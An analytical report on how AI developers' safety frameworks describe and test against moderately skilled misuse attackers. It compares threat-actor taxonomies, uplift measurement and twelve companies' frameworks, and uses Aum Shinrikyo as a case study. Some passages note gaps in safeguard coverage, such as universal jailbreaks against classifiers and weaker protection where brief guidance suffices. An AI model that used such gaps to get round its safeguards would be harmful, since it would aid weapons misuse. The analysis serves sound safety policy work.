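# Moderately skilled attackers and the coverage of AI misuse safeguards

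## Novices, state programs and the attackers between them

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies for keeping those models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. Every such policy depends on assumptions about the attacker, who is usually imagined as either a novice or a state program. A novice could do little harm without the model. A state program is a government effort with its own specialists, facilities and budget, and it could do great harm even without AI.

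Many people are neither novices nor part of a state program. One example would be a laboratory technician with a biology degree, eight years at the bench and enough savings to live on for a year. She can run routine procedures unsupervised and notices when one has gone wrong, but she has never designed a research project and has no team, specialised facility or government backing. A small criminal group with one gifted programmer belongs in roughly the same category, as does a hacking contractor who sometimes works for an intelligence service. Moderately skilled attackers like these have real training, money or organisation but lack the resources of a state program. Several developers' frameworks mention attackers of middling skill, but that does not show that anyone has tested a safeguard against them.

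### Frameworks, thresholds, uplift and safeguard layers

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework that September. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025, and California law now requires large developers to do so. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes the frameworks as nested if-then commitments. If a model's measured abilities cross a stated threshold, the developer applies a stated safeguard. For example, it might limit the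 model to verified users at one threshold and withhold it from the public at a higher one.

Anthropic has changed how firmly these commitments bind it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anyone who finds a particular attacker in the later document has to check whether it appears in the company's plans or in the industry recommendations.

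The line is a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which METR reproduces, if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI uses "novice" for anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Developers sometimes act before they know that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic switched on stronger protections as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because after testing the model it could no longer confidently rule out that it would help one kind of attacker, people with basic science or engineering backgrounds, develop such weapons.

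Uplift is the improvement an AI model gives an attacker over what that attacker could do without it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes a typical measurement, in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on the graders' rubric, and those with a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. Relative uplift is the ratio of the aided result to the unaided one, here about 2.5, which is below the 2.8 Anthropic had set as its level of concern. Absolute uplift is the difference between the two, here 38 percentage points. Strictly, both terms refer to the chance of success, and the score on a written plan is only a proxy for that, since every participant in the trial still made critical errors.

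Any figure for uplift depends on what the unaided attacker is allowed to use, and companies have chosen different baselines. According to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever was publicly available at the time of the test. The Forum points out that under a baseline like Amazon's, each new model can look like a small step as public tools improve, even while attackers grow steadily more capable.

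A safeguard layer is one of several barriers to misuse, such as the model's own training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes others: classifiers, which are separate AI models that read prompts and answers as they pass and block dangerous ones; manual vetting of customers who need those classifiers switched off; payments to outsiders who report ways around the defences; and monitoring of black markets for stolen credentials. Securing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, is another layer, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the other safeguards. Zhang uses the familiar comparison with stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but the stack is safer than any one slice. This holds only if the holes do not line up for the attacker in question.

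### Where the two pictures came from

Concern about AI misuse focused first on novices, because chatbots might let many untrained people do what only a few could do before. In 2023 Soice and colleagues ran a classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists relevant information about dangerous biology. The exercise had no control group, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, so it could not show how much the chatbots added to an ordinary search. The 2024 text of Anthropic's policy, preserved in ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, nonetheless justifies its threshold on the grounds that helping people with basic technical backgrounds could greatly increase the number of actors able to cause mass harm, and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve in step.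 By May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described "non-expert uplift" as an emerging consensus. It added that full agreement extended only to measuring help for low-skilled actors, although several companies also had thresholds for experts.

States entered the discussion through research on how model weights might be stolen. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, published a scale that grades attackers in five steps, from amateurs to the most capable states. Developers adopted it for their security commitments. The scale grades the ability to break into a company, which has little to do with the ability to make a weapon. The technician might be a serious danger in a laboratory but have no skill at hacking. Google DeepMind draws this distinction in its own framework, in a passage that Zhang reproduces. It states that the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain most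 from help with weapons are unlikely to pose much threat of theft even at the middle step of RAND's scale.

State programs later appeared in weapons thresholds as well. In the version history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) dates its first threshold for "moderately resourced state programs" to March 2025. By July 2026, that upper threshold referred to a well-resourced team. Anthropic's example is a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Such a team is much closer to the middle of the range than a government laboratory is, though still far above one technician with savings.

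Developers have two reasons for leaving the strongest states aside. The first is that states need less help. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of CSIS, a Washington research institute, compares an attacker's expertise, money, materials and access to the rungs of a ladder, and the harmful outcome to a gate at some height. A model can add rungs, but a state already has most of them. An earlier Anthropic security standard followed this reasoning. It excluded state-sponsored programs that target the company because Anthropic expected further tests to confirm that the model added little to their ability to do harm.

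The second reason is that states are very hard to stop. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it wrote that a single company would struggle to reach the higher levels of protection alone, and cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claims only that most attackers would find its weights difficult to steal. This claim excludes sophisticated insiders and anyone backed by a nation-state.

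Neither reason applies well to the technician. She has some of the necessary skills but lacks others, so a model could help her a great deal. She also has no intelligence service to steal the weights for her, so ordinary safeguards on a hosted model should be able to cover her use of it.

The case for focusing on novices is mostly about numbers, and Gupta and colleagues make it with unusual candour. Their study, led by Amazon, had 527 participants draft attack plans and 67 experts grade them. Participants in the biological part needed at least one college course in a relevant subject, but could not have a degree in the field or equivalent experience. The study gives two reasons for this upper limit. The first is that medium- and high-skill people already know enough to plan or carry out an attack, so including them would make existing expertise look like help from the model. The second is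 that frameworks mostly focus on whether a model newly enables people who posed no credible threat before.

The second reason is a fair reading of many frameworks. The first is an assumption that the study could not check, because it recruited nobody above the ceiling. It is also a strong assumption, because the ceiling is so low that it implies a biology graduate with some bench experience can already manage a mass-casualty attack unaided. A control group should in any case prevent prior skill from being mistaken for uplift. If trained people with the model do better than equally trained people without it, the difference is uplift.

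The number of people at each skill level does not by itself show where a model would add the most successful attacks, either. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, and a technician's from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100. The novice's chance grows fivefold and the technician's threefold, but the technician's absolute gain is fifty times the novice's. Fifty novices would therefore have to make the attempt for every technician who did for the model to add as many successes among novices. There may well be that many. But would-be attackers are rare at every skill level, and the size of a profession is a poor guide to how many of its members would try.

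### When an attacker counts as covered

A fixed definition of "covered" makes it possible to test whether a framework deals with a given attacker. An attacker is covered if the framework names that attacker, someone has measured the uplift the attacker would get, and testers have tried the safeguards at the attacker's level of effort. A framework can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

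Zhang collected every description of an attacker in twelve developers' frameworks and found that a few specify education, time and budget, while others use labels such as "well-resourced" without explaining them. Some, including Cohere's, Naver's and Nvidia's, describe no attacker at all. This vagueness makes the technician hard to classify. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a "basic technical background", so on paper she belongs with the least skilled attackers its framework considers. Yet the rules of the Amazon study would exclude her as too expert. An older Anthropic standard, quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, described attackers with funding and up to a year to spend but no specialised expertise at the outset. Those attackers have the same money and time as the technician but lack the training that sets her apart.

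Trials have to include trained people like her, because nobody can safely infer her uplift from a novice's. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it does not know the skill levels of real attackers, and adds that experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by practice and can hardly pass on in writing. A technician already has some of that skill. Written advice from a model might help her more than it helps a novice, because she can act on it, or less, because she already knows much of it.

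The last condition concerns effort. A safeguard that stops an impatient amateur in an afternoon has not been tested against someone who can work at it for a year. The kind of help an attacker needs matters as much as the time they have. Anthropic designed its 2025 safeguards mainly to stop non-experts who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore focused on "universal jailbreaks", which get past the defences on nearly every question in a field. It acknowledged that protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough, and judged such threats less likely. That judgement is plausible for novices, but it may discount a trained person stuck on two or three problems, although the classifiers also aim to block short requests.

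An attacker who meets all three conditions may still succeed, because coverage means only that evidence about that attacker exists, and the evidence may show that the safeguards fail. Coverage can also never be complete. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary hearing in February 2026 that current tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Coverage also has to be judged separately for each kind of harm. Amazon's framework, as quoted by Zhang, refers to a non-expert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to a "moderately skilled actor" for cyberattacks, so it includes the criminal group's programmer but not the technician.

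## Describing a moderately skilled attacker precisely

A developer who wants to test a safeguard against a "moderately skilled" attacker has to decide whom to recruit to play the attacker, how long to give them and how much they may spend. The phrase doesn't determine any of these choices, because skill, money, time and organisation vary separately. Zhang describes two attackers who would both count as moderately capable. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone for several months with very little money. The other is a group of five criminals with rented infrastructure and moderate funds who want a quick pay-off. The researcher already has the relevant knowledge, so Zhang would test whether a model helps people with doctorates to plan and organise such work. The criminals know little about their targets, so he would test whether a model fills that gap over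 several sessions. A developer would learn little about either attacker from a test designed for an average of the two.

Several groups have tried to grade attackers more exactly. Their schemes agree fairly well on amateurs and the strongest states, but much less on the attackers in between.

### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) devised its operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, to describe attempts to steal model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprint the definitions in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting the research ideas behind AI models.

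| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure for attacks |
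| OC3 (insiders) | An employee with much less expertise | Not stated | Much less than the ten professionals have | Access to sensitive company resources |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure developed over decades |

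Each level is defined by its upper limit. An operation counts as OC2 if it is no stronger than one capable person working for several weeks with $10,000. Anything stronger, up to ten professionals with $1 million, is OC3. That range is wide enough to include both two friends with $20,000 and a famous criminal gang.

RAND grades operations, and the same attacker can run operations at different levels. A capable group of hackers operates at OC2 when it carries out an untargeted or low-priority attack, and might reach OC3 when it puts its best people on one target for months. Calling a group "OC3" is therefore shorthand for the highest level it could reach.

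OC3 is also the most mixed of the levels. It includes criminal gangs, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. RAND groups them because a robust defence against any of them would require about the same investment from a company. That is sensible for planning a security budget but less useful for judging what an AI model would add. A disgruntled employee already has access but may lack the technical skill of a criminal gang, which starts without access.

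RAND combines attackers' funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure into one scale, on which each level includes all the capacities of the levels below. It acknowledges that this is a simplification, but argues that companies and policymakers need some series of steps to match stronger security to more dangerous models. However, an attacker with plenty of money and little skill has no natural place on the scale.

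### Grading by experience and by type of help

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) grades attackers mainly by their cybersecurity experience. The grades are for use in a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. From lowest to highest, the seven tiers are the non-technical novice, the technical non-expert (such as a data analyst), the cybersecurity apprentice (one to three years of professional experience), the practitioner (three to ten years), the expert, the moderately resourced nation-state and the well-resourced nation-state.

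These tiers distinguish mid-level skill more finely than RAND's scale does, but they barely separate attackers by budget. The four lowest tiers all have a budget of up to $1,000. The next budget that Goemans and colleagues state is $1 million to $10 million, for moderately resourced states and commercial intrusion companies. They list the cybersecurity expert between the two without defining it, so an attacker with $50,000 to spend has no defined place. They name equivalents for RAND's OC1, OC4 and OC5 but not for OC2 or OC3.

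The missing definition also affects measurement. Goemans and colleagues define uplift as help that brings an attacker up to the equivalent of a higher tier, so nobody can test whether a model turns a practitioner into an expert until someone says what an expert can do. Under their definition, a model that let a practitioner attack ten times as many victims at the same level of skill would not provide uplift. They recognise this second problem and call for a fuller account of uplift that includes larger and more frequent attacks.

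*Threat Models* (2024), by the AI security company Irregular, includes help of that sort in a matrix of risks. The rows are levels of expertise: non-technical people, technical non-experts, niche experts, cybersecurity experts and nation-states, with a last row for AI models acting on their own. The columns are three kinds of uplift: greater expertise, greater scale and the creation of tools for others to use. For a technical non-expert, greater expertise means being able to run an attack from beginning to end. For a niche expert, such as a cybercrime organisation, it means reaching hardened targets, and greater scale means committing more of the crimes it already commits. A trial that measured only new abilities would miss those extra crimes. But the matrix has no figures for money, headcount or time, so a tester could not use it alone to set up a trial.

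### Who belongs in the middle

The disgruntled employee appears in two of these schemes, at very different levels. Goemans and colleagues use a "disgruntled worker" as their example of a non-technical novice and equate that tier with OC1. RAND puts disgruntled employees in OC3. Both placements make sense, since RAND means someone inside the company under attack, possibly a senior researcher, while Goemans and colleagues mean someone with a grievance and no technical skill. But a reader who saw only the two grades would think they described different kinds of people.

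Criminals are just as hard to rank. RAND assigns many world-renowned hacker groups to OC3, its highest level for attackers without state resources. Irregular ranks a cybercrime organisation one row below a cybersecurity expert, although RAND models such an organisation as a team of ten experienced professionals. Goemans and colleagues include opportunistic criminals in their apprentice tier, with a budget of $1,000 each, and have no tier for a wealthy gang.

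The schemes are also less independent than they look, so where they agree, the agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Goemans and colleagues relied mainly on the same report for their account of cyber risks, along with advice from the UK's AI Safety Institute, and Zhang also drew on the report. The schemes seem to disagree more about labels than about abilities. RAND found that the experts it consulted disagreed less about what attackers up to OC3 could do than about what attackers at higher levels could do.

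A more serious limitation is that all three schemes grade hackers, so the laboratory technician would rank at or near the bottom of each. Anyone worried about biological weapons needs a scheme that measures her laboratory knowledge.

### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang's taxonomy covers both weapons and cyberattacks, and it treats six attributes separately instead of adding them up. Technical sophistication means skill with AI models specifically. It ranges from using a chatbot's normal interface, to running one's own copy of a model and building systems around it, to altering a model's weights, to advancing the field. Prior domain knowledge is what the attacker knows about the harmful subject without AI. In the middle tiers, an "aware" attacker can follow a protocol, an "educated" one can plan an approach, and a "skilled" one can carry out the work and solve problems independently.

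The lowest tier of organisational capacity is one person or a cluster of up to four. The next three tiers are groups of up to about twelve with an informal leader, up to thirty with defined roles, and up to a hundred with a central command. The highest tier is institutions that keep their knowledge when individuals leave. Zhang cites research by Asal and Rethemeyer that linked the size and connectedness of terrorist organisations to how many people they killed.

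Operational infrastructure is what the attacker already has. Its four tiers are public resources, restricted resources that belong to someone else, purpose-built facilities of the attacker's own, and large facilities that can run for a long time. Financial capacity is how much the attacker could still spend, with boundaries at $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million. Zhang based these boundaries partly on a study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Time horizon has boundaries at a day, a week, a month and six months.

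The evidence for the time boundaries is thin. For physical attacks, Zhang relies on a database of 1,360 American terrorism cases, of which only 272 had usable dates. One in five of those plotters planned for ten days or less, and 98% finished within three years. For cyberattacks, he uses the time intruders spend inside a network before detection, which had a median of 14 days in 2025. As he acknowledges, the terrorism data measure preparation, while the cyberattack data measure the attack itself. The top tier also groups a technician who has a year to spare with a government that can spend a decade.

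The taxonomy has five tiers for five of the attributes and four for infrastructure, which allows 12,500 profiles. Nobody could test them all, and RAND could fairly defend its single scale on that basis. A tester can instead write out a few profiles that resemble plausible people, and Zhang permits a range of tiers where an attribute is uncertain.

Assigning the tiers takes judgement, and Zhang's examples are inconsistent. He describes the graduate researcher as having minimal experience with AI beyond consumer chatbots, but grades them as someone who can run their own models. He calls the criminals' fluency with AI "intermediate" but grades it "advanced". Two careful evaluators might easily differ by a tier. Zhang checked the taxonomy against a published list of criteria, but reports no trial in which several people graded the same attacker.

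### Three attackers in the middle

The attributes are easier to judge when applied to particular people. The technician can be compared with two imagined groups. The first is eight people with a shared cause, $400,000 from a donor and two years to spend. Two members have graduate degrees in biology but have never worked on weapons, and the group rents laboratory space. The second is a ransomware crew of twenty, which locks victims' data and demands payment to release it. Different members break in, write software and negotiate.

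| Attribute | Lone technician | Small funded group | Ransomware crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI models | Basic: uses chatbots | Intermediate: one member can run a model locally | Advanced: builds tools around models |
| Domain knowledge | Skilled at the bench, weak at planning | Educated in biology | Skilled in hacking, uninformed about biology |
| Organisation | Alone | Informal group | Specialised roles |
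| Infrastructure | Privileged while employed, otherwise general | Privileged: rented laboratory | Dedicated: own servers and software |
| Money | Minimal or low | Moderate | Moderate or high |
| Time | A year | Two years | Weeks per victim, years overall |

The technician does not fit neatly into a single tier even for domain knowledge. Zhang ranks the ability to plan an approach below the ability to work and solve problems independently, as though people learned to plan first. The technician has bench skills but no experience of planning. One of the typologies behind Zhang's tiers, by the biosecurity scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, has a similar gap. Its "sub-experts" have advanced theory but lack practical experience with weapons, so they resemble the group's two biologists more than the technician. A useful profile would grade planning and bench work separately.

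Her other grades depend on one another. If she leaves her job to gain time, she loses the laboratory that came with it. Her savings have to pay for food and rent, so she might have a few hundred dollars left for the project. Raising her time to the top tier without changing her other grades would describe someone much better equipped than she is.

The group is hard to rate because it is unclear whose knowledge to count. It rates as "educated" because of two people, and would drop to the bottom tier if they left or quarrelled with the others. The group could use its money to make up for some weaknesses by hiring staff, buying equipment or paying for more use of an AI model. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded more often at cyber tasks when they could use more computation. The group would also be hard to place on RAND's scale, because its money suggests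 OC3 but its hacking skills suggest OC1.

The crew needs two profiles, one for cyberattacks and another for biology, because its expertise does not carry over from one to the other. Its money and time also depend on whether they are measured for one operation or over a longer period. Conti, a real ransomware gang, spent about $6 million in a year on salaries, tools and services, according to a press report that Zhang cites. That is well above RAND's OC3 budget of $1 million, but RAND's figure is for one operation and Conti's spending covered a year of them. The crew may spend three weeks on each victim but remain in business for years. A tester who gave participants three weeks would be simulating one attack, without the experience the crew gained from earlier ones.

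A trial could look for a different benefit in each of these profiles. The technician might gain most from help with planning, the group from help with practical problems, and the crew from help attacking more victims or better-defended ones. These are guesses that only a trial with suitable participants could confirm.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese sect, made the best-known attempt by a wealthy private group to build weapons of mass destruction, and its record shows how poorly money and education can predict success. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, treat its work as a series of complex engineering projects. Zhang estimates from their research that Aum's programme to make the nerve agent sarin cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars. That places Aum in his highest financial tier, which he associates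 with states and groups that have nearly the resources of a state.

The sect also had trained people and facilities. It had its first toxin laboratory by 1990 and later replaced it with two others, according to Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999). Its members included doctors and nurses, sixteen of whom went to Zaire with its leader in 1993 hoping to obtain the Ebola virus. On Zhang's scales, Aum would rank at or near the top for money and time, and high for organisation and infrastructure. It was at the upper edge of the middle tier because it was far richer than the group of eight but had no government backing.

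The sect's biological programme failed completely. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (2025) counts ten unsuccessful attempts to use anthrax or botulinum toxin. During one of them, in Tokyo's Kameido district in the summer of 1993, neighbours noticed a foul smell and a mist coming from the roof of the sect's headquarters. They made 118 complaints in one day, according to *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, but nobody fell ill with anthrax.

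Researchers explain the failures in different ways. *Anthrax revisited* (2023) attributes the anthrax failures to the sect's use of a weakened strain that also serves as an animal vaccine. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) emphasises the difficulty of spreading the material, and notes that the sect caused no disease despite a well-equipped laboratory and repeated attempts. Olson leaves open whether the sect had the wrong agents, the wrong facilities or too little knowledge of how to use them. These explanations are compatible because the sect may have failed at several steps, so solving one problem might not have been enough.

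Its chemical programme went differently. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* lists three sarin attacks within about a year. In March 1994, members tried to kill the leader of a rival sect, but their equipment malfunctioned and contaminated them instead. That June, an attack in the town of Matsumoto killed seven people. In March 1995, the sect released sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500.

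The same organisation, with the same leader and wealth, therefore improved quickly in chemistry and got nowhere in biology. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the sect, offered an explanation in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He argued that someone with suitable training in chemistry can follow a recipe, but that in biology "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." If he is right, the sect's money could buy equipment and further attempts but not this practical skill, and its members' medical education was no substitute for it. The technician, with almost no money, may have more of this skill than the sect's doctors had.

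Comparisons with other attackers also count against money as a predictor. By Zhang's figures, the sarin programme cost more than seventy times as much as the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. These were very different kinds of attack, so the comparison is weak evidence about what money achieves within one kind. The anthrax letters of 2001 are a closer comparison. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (2022), they were the only successful bioterrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen, and investigators attributed them to an American biodefence researcher who had taken the material from his laboratory. On Zhang's scales he would rank low for money and organisation, but at the top for domain knowledge, with privileged access to infrastructure.

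Persistence mattered too. Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failure did not dissuade the sect from pursuing biological weapons. It had time to continue partly because the authorities left it alone. In Kameido, officials asked to inspect the building and members refused. The police already suspected the sect of abducting people but lacked strong evidence. Zhang's attributes do not cover this freedom from interference, although RAND lists legal cover among the advantages of a state at OC4. A lone technician might escape attention because she is inconspicuous, while a rich group might lose its advantage the first time someone searches its premises.

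Aum Shinrikyo is a single case, and few others are comparable, so it cannot establish a general rule. Researchers learned about its biological work partly by interviewing members, some of them on death row. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* credits these interviews with shedding new light on a neglected programme, and *Anthrax revisited* adds that the Japanese authorities uncovered only a small part of it. Still, the case gives testers a reason to record the field and kind of an attacker's training, and whether they have practised it, as well as their degrees and money. A tester who considered only money and staff would have judged Aum far more dangerous with anthrax than the researcher whom investigators blamed for the anthrax letters.

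## Finding which attackers each safety framework names

After describing an attacker, a tester checks whether a developer's framework covers them. Searching the document for "skilled" or "expert" is not enough, because frameworks mention people for different reasons. A sentence may describe someone a dangerous model would help, someone the safeguards should stop, or a thief who wants the model's weights, and these are often different people.

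### Reading one threshold closely

CB-1 is the lower of the two weapons thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The policy's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate STEM degree.

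The safeguards that go with CB-1 have a broader target than the threshold itself. Anthropic recommends that any developer with a CB-1 model show convincingly that neither using the product nor stealing the weights would make "individual users and relatively small teams" much more dangerous. That wording sets no upper limit on skill, so it includes the laboratory technician and seems to include the imagined group of eight with $400,000, although the group's two biologists have more training than the threshold's example.

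However, the phrase about small teams is in the column of recommendations for the whole industry. In the column for its own plans, Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards at least as strong as they are now, but doesn't describe whom they should stop. It expects to meet the recommended standard continuously but says it cannot guarantee this, because attackers keep adapting. Anthropic therefore thinks its safeguards should stop the technician and expects that they will, but has not promised it.

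The people safeguards should stop also differ by threshold. For models that could help create novel weapons, the recommended standard extends to "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors". For models that could automate AI research, it extends to users backed by leading states and to the developer's own staff, including the chief executive. An organisation as large and rich as Aum Shinrikyo is not a small team, so the CB-1 standard may not cover it, but the standard for novel weapons would.

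Definitions often appear in footnotes, and exclusions may be easier to find in a change log than in the main text. In May 2025, for instance, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards. It explained in the change log that its weapons scenarios depended on large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft by an employee. That reasoning makes sense for many novices, but is less reassuring about a trained person who needs only one copy of the model.

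Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the ransomware crew does not appear in it. Anthropic says the policy is not meant to be comprehensive and that other documents, such as its usage policy, address other concerns. The framework therefore provides no evidence about the crew, but this does not mean the company does nothing about criminals.

### What twelve frameworks say

The table summarizes Zhang's survey of twelve developers' frameworks as they stood on 21 April 2026. Anthropic's entry is based on version 3.4, which replaced the version he read. The other entries are as he recorded them.

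| Developer and date | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (February 2025) | "a non-subject matter expert" | "a moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Known weapons: people with "basic technical backgrounds"; novel weapons: "a well-resourced team" | No threshold |
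| Cohere (February 2025), Naver (August 2024), Nvidia (February 2025) | None described | None described |
| G42 (February 2025) | Someone "with only introductory biology experience"; "even a determined actor" | "even a determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
| Magic (July 2024) | A "non-expert malicious actor or an expert" | A "malicious expert actor"; a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
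| Meta (April 2026) | "low and moderate skill actors"; "small cells" of such people; "high-skilled actors", alone or in a well-resourced group; "a group with extensive resources" | None, but expert teams serve as a measure of difficulty |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | A "medium-skilled actor", such as someone with a STEM education; an expert with PhD-level education in a related field | A low-skilled actor; a "low-to-medium skilled" actor; "a well-resourced and expert actor" |
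| OpenAI (April 2025) | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background; "an expert"; "non-state actors"; "terrorists" | "unilateral actors"; "professional hackers" |
| xAI (December 2025) | Nothing more specific than "terrorists" | None described |

Four of the twelve frameworks use a word such as "moderate" or "medium" for an attacker. Amazon does so only for cyberattacks, Google DeepMind and Meta only for weapons, and Microsoft for both. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, doesn't use such a word but describes a moderately skilled attacker in more detail than any of the others. Some frameworks therefore consider attackers who are neither novices nor states.

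Frameworks that mention moderately skilled attackers often group them with low-skilled ones in a single phrase. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium" resources, Microsoft's cyber section to "low-to-medium" skill, and Meta to cells of "low or moderate" skill. A developer could test only novices and still claim to have tested someone within the range. Amazon's wording on cyberattacks and Microsoft's on weapons do not allow this, because each describes a moderately skilled person separately.

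Google DeepMind's phrase also refers to resources but not to skill. It covers the technician, who has few resources, but also a retired weapons scientist on a small pension, who would count as an expert under almost any other framework. Meta's wording makes finer distinctions than the rest because it separates skill from organisation and money. It distinguishes a small cell of moderately skilled people from one such person and from a rich group of specialists. But Zhang found no explanation of where low skill ends and moderate skill begins, in Meta's framework or in others that use such labels.

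The table does not show what role each attacker plays in its framework. Google DeepMind's "well-resourced state actors" appear on the same page as its discussion of who might steal model weights, so the phrase may describe thieves. OpenAI's "terrorists" and "professional hackers" appear about ten pages after its thresholds, and probably do not define them. The word "even" in G42's "even a determined actor" suggests that the safeguards must withstand this attacker. Using the survey to judge a framework therefore requires reading the sentence around each phrase to decide which role the attacker plays.

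Some of the phrases describe how hard a task is rather than who the attacker is. Meta's cyber section, as Zhang quotes it, refers to things that "would take human expert teams one month or more" to find, but the person using the model could be anyone. This kind of threshold covers the middle tier because it applies to every user, so no attacker can fall between two descriptions. However, when the developer later has to decide how hard testers should try to break the safeguards, the threshold gives them no attacker to imitate.

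Vague descriptions of attackers also cause problems for capability tests. Zhang points out that the same companies want realistic tests. Meta intends to model competent, motivated adversaries and account for their money and laboratory access. Microsoft wants testers to assume the resources that real attackers would have, and OpenAI aims for the high end of what attackers could get out of a model. Nobody can check whether a test meets these aims without knowing who the attackers are. For example, Zhang notes that testers can count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in five tries, or at least once in a hundred. A hundred tries may be realistic for a patient group with money but not for an amateur in a hurry.

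Magic's undergraduate is a more useful description because it is specific enough to test. A tester could recruit talented computer science students, give them three months and a computing budget of $1 million, and see how far they got. Few undergraduates have $1 million, but others could argue about whether the budget was right. By comparison, "unilateral actors" in OpenAI's framework might mean lone individuals or any group acting on its own initiative, and the ransomware crew fits only the second meaning.

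The survey also helps test the Frontier Model Forum's claim that developers fully agree on measuring help for low-skilled people. Most of the frameworks that describe a weapons attacker include someone with little skill, such as Amazon's non-expert or G42's person with introductory biology. Microsoft is the exception, since its least skilled weapons attacker is "medium-skilled". But Microsoft's example of medium skill is a STEM education, which is also Anthropic's example of a basic background, so the two companies may be worried about much the same people under different labels.

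Zhang notes that most descriptions of attackers seeking weapons concern chemical and biological weapons, with much less on radiological and nuclear ones. Zhang also notes that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, have largely not published descriptions of attackers.

### When trained people count as novices

OpenAI would class a biology graduate who has never worked in a laboratory as a novice, Anthropic would class her as a person with a basic technical background, and Microsoft would class her as a medium-skilled actor. She would have too much training to fit G42's phrase about introductory biology. Amazon might call her "a non-subject matter expert", depending on whether it takes the subject to be biology in general or biological weapons in particular. Amazon's example of a moderately skilled hacker has undergraduate-level understanding, so by analogy it might consider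 her moderately skilled too.

Comparing frameworks by their labels is therefore misleading. If Microsoft announced that it had tested its safeguards against medium-skilled actors, and Anthropic that it had tested against people with basic backgrounds, Microsoft would appear to have done more, though both might have recruited the same graduates. The examples in brackets and footnotes are better evidence of which attackers each framework means.

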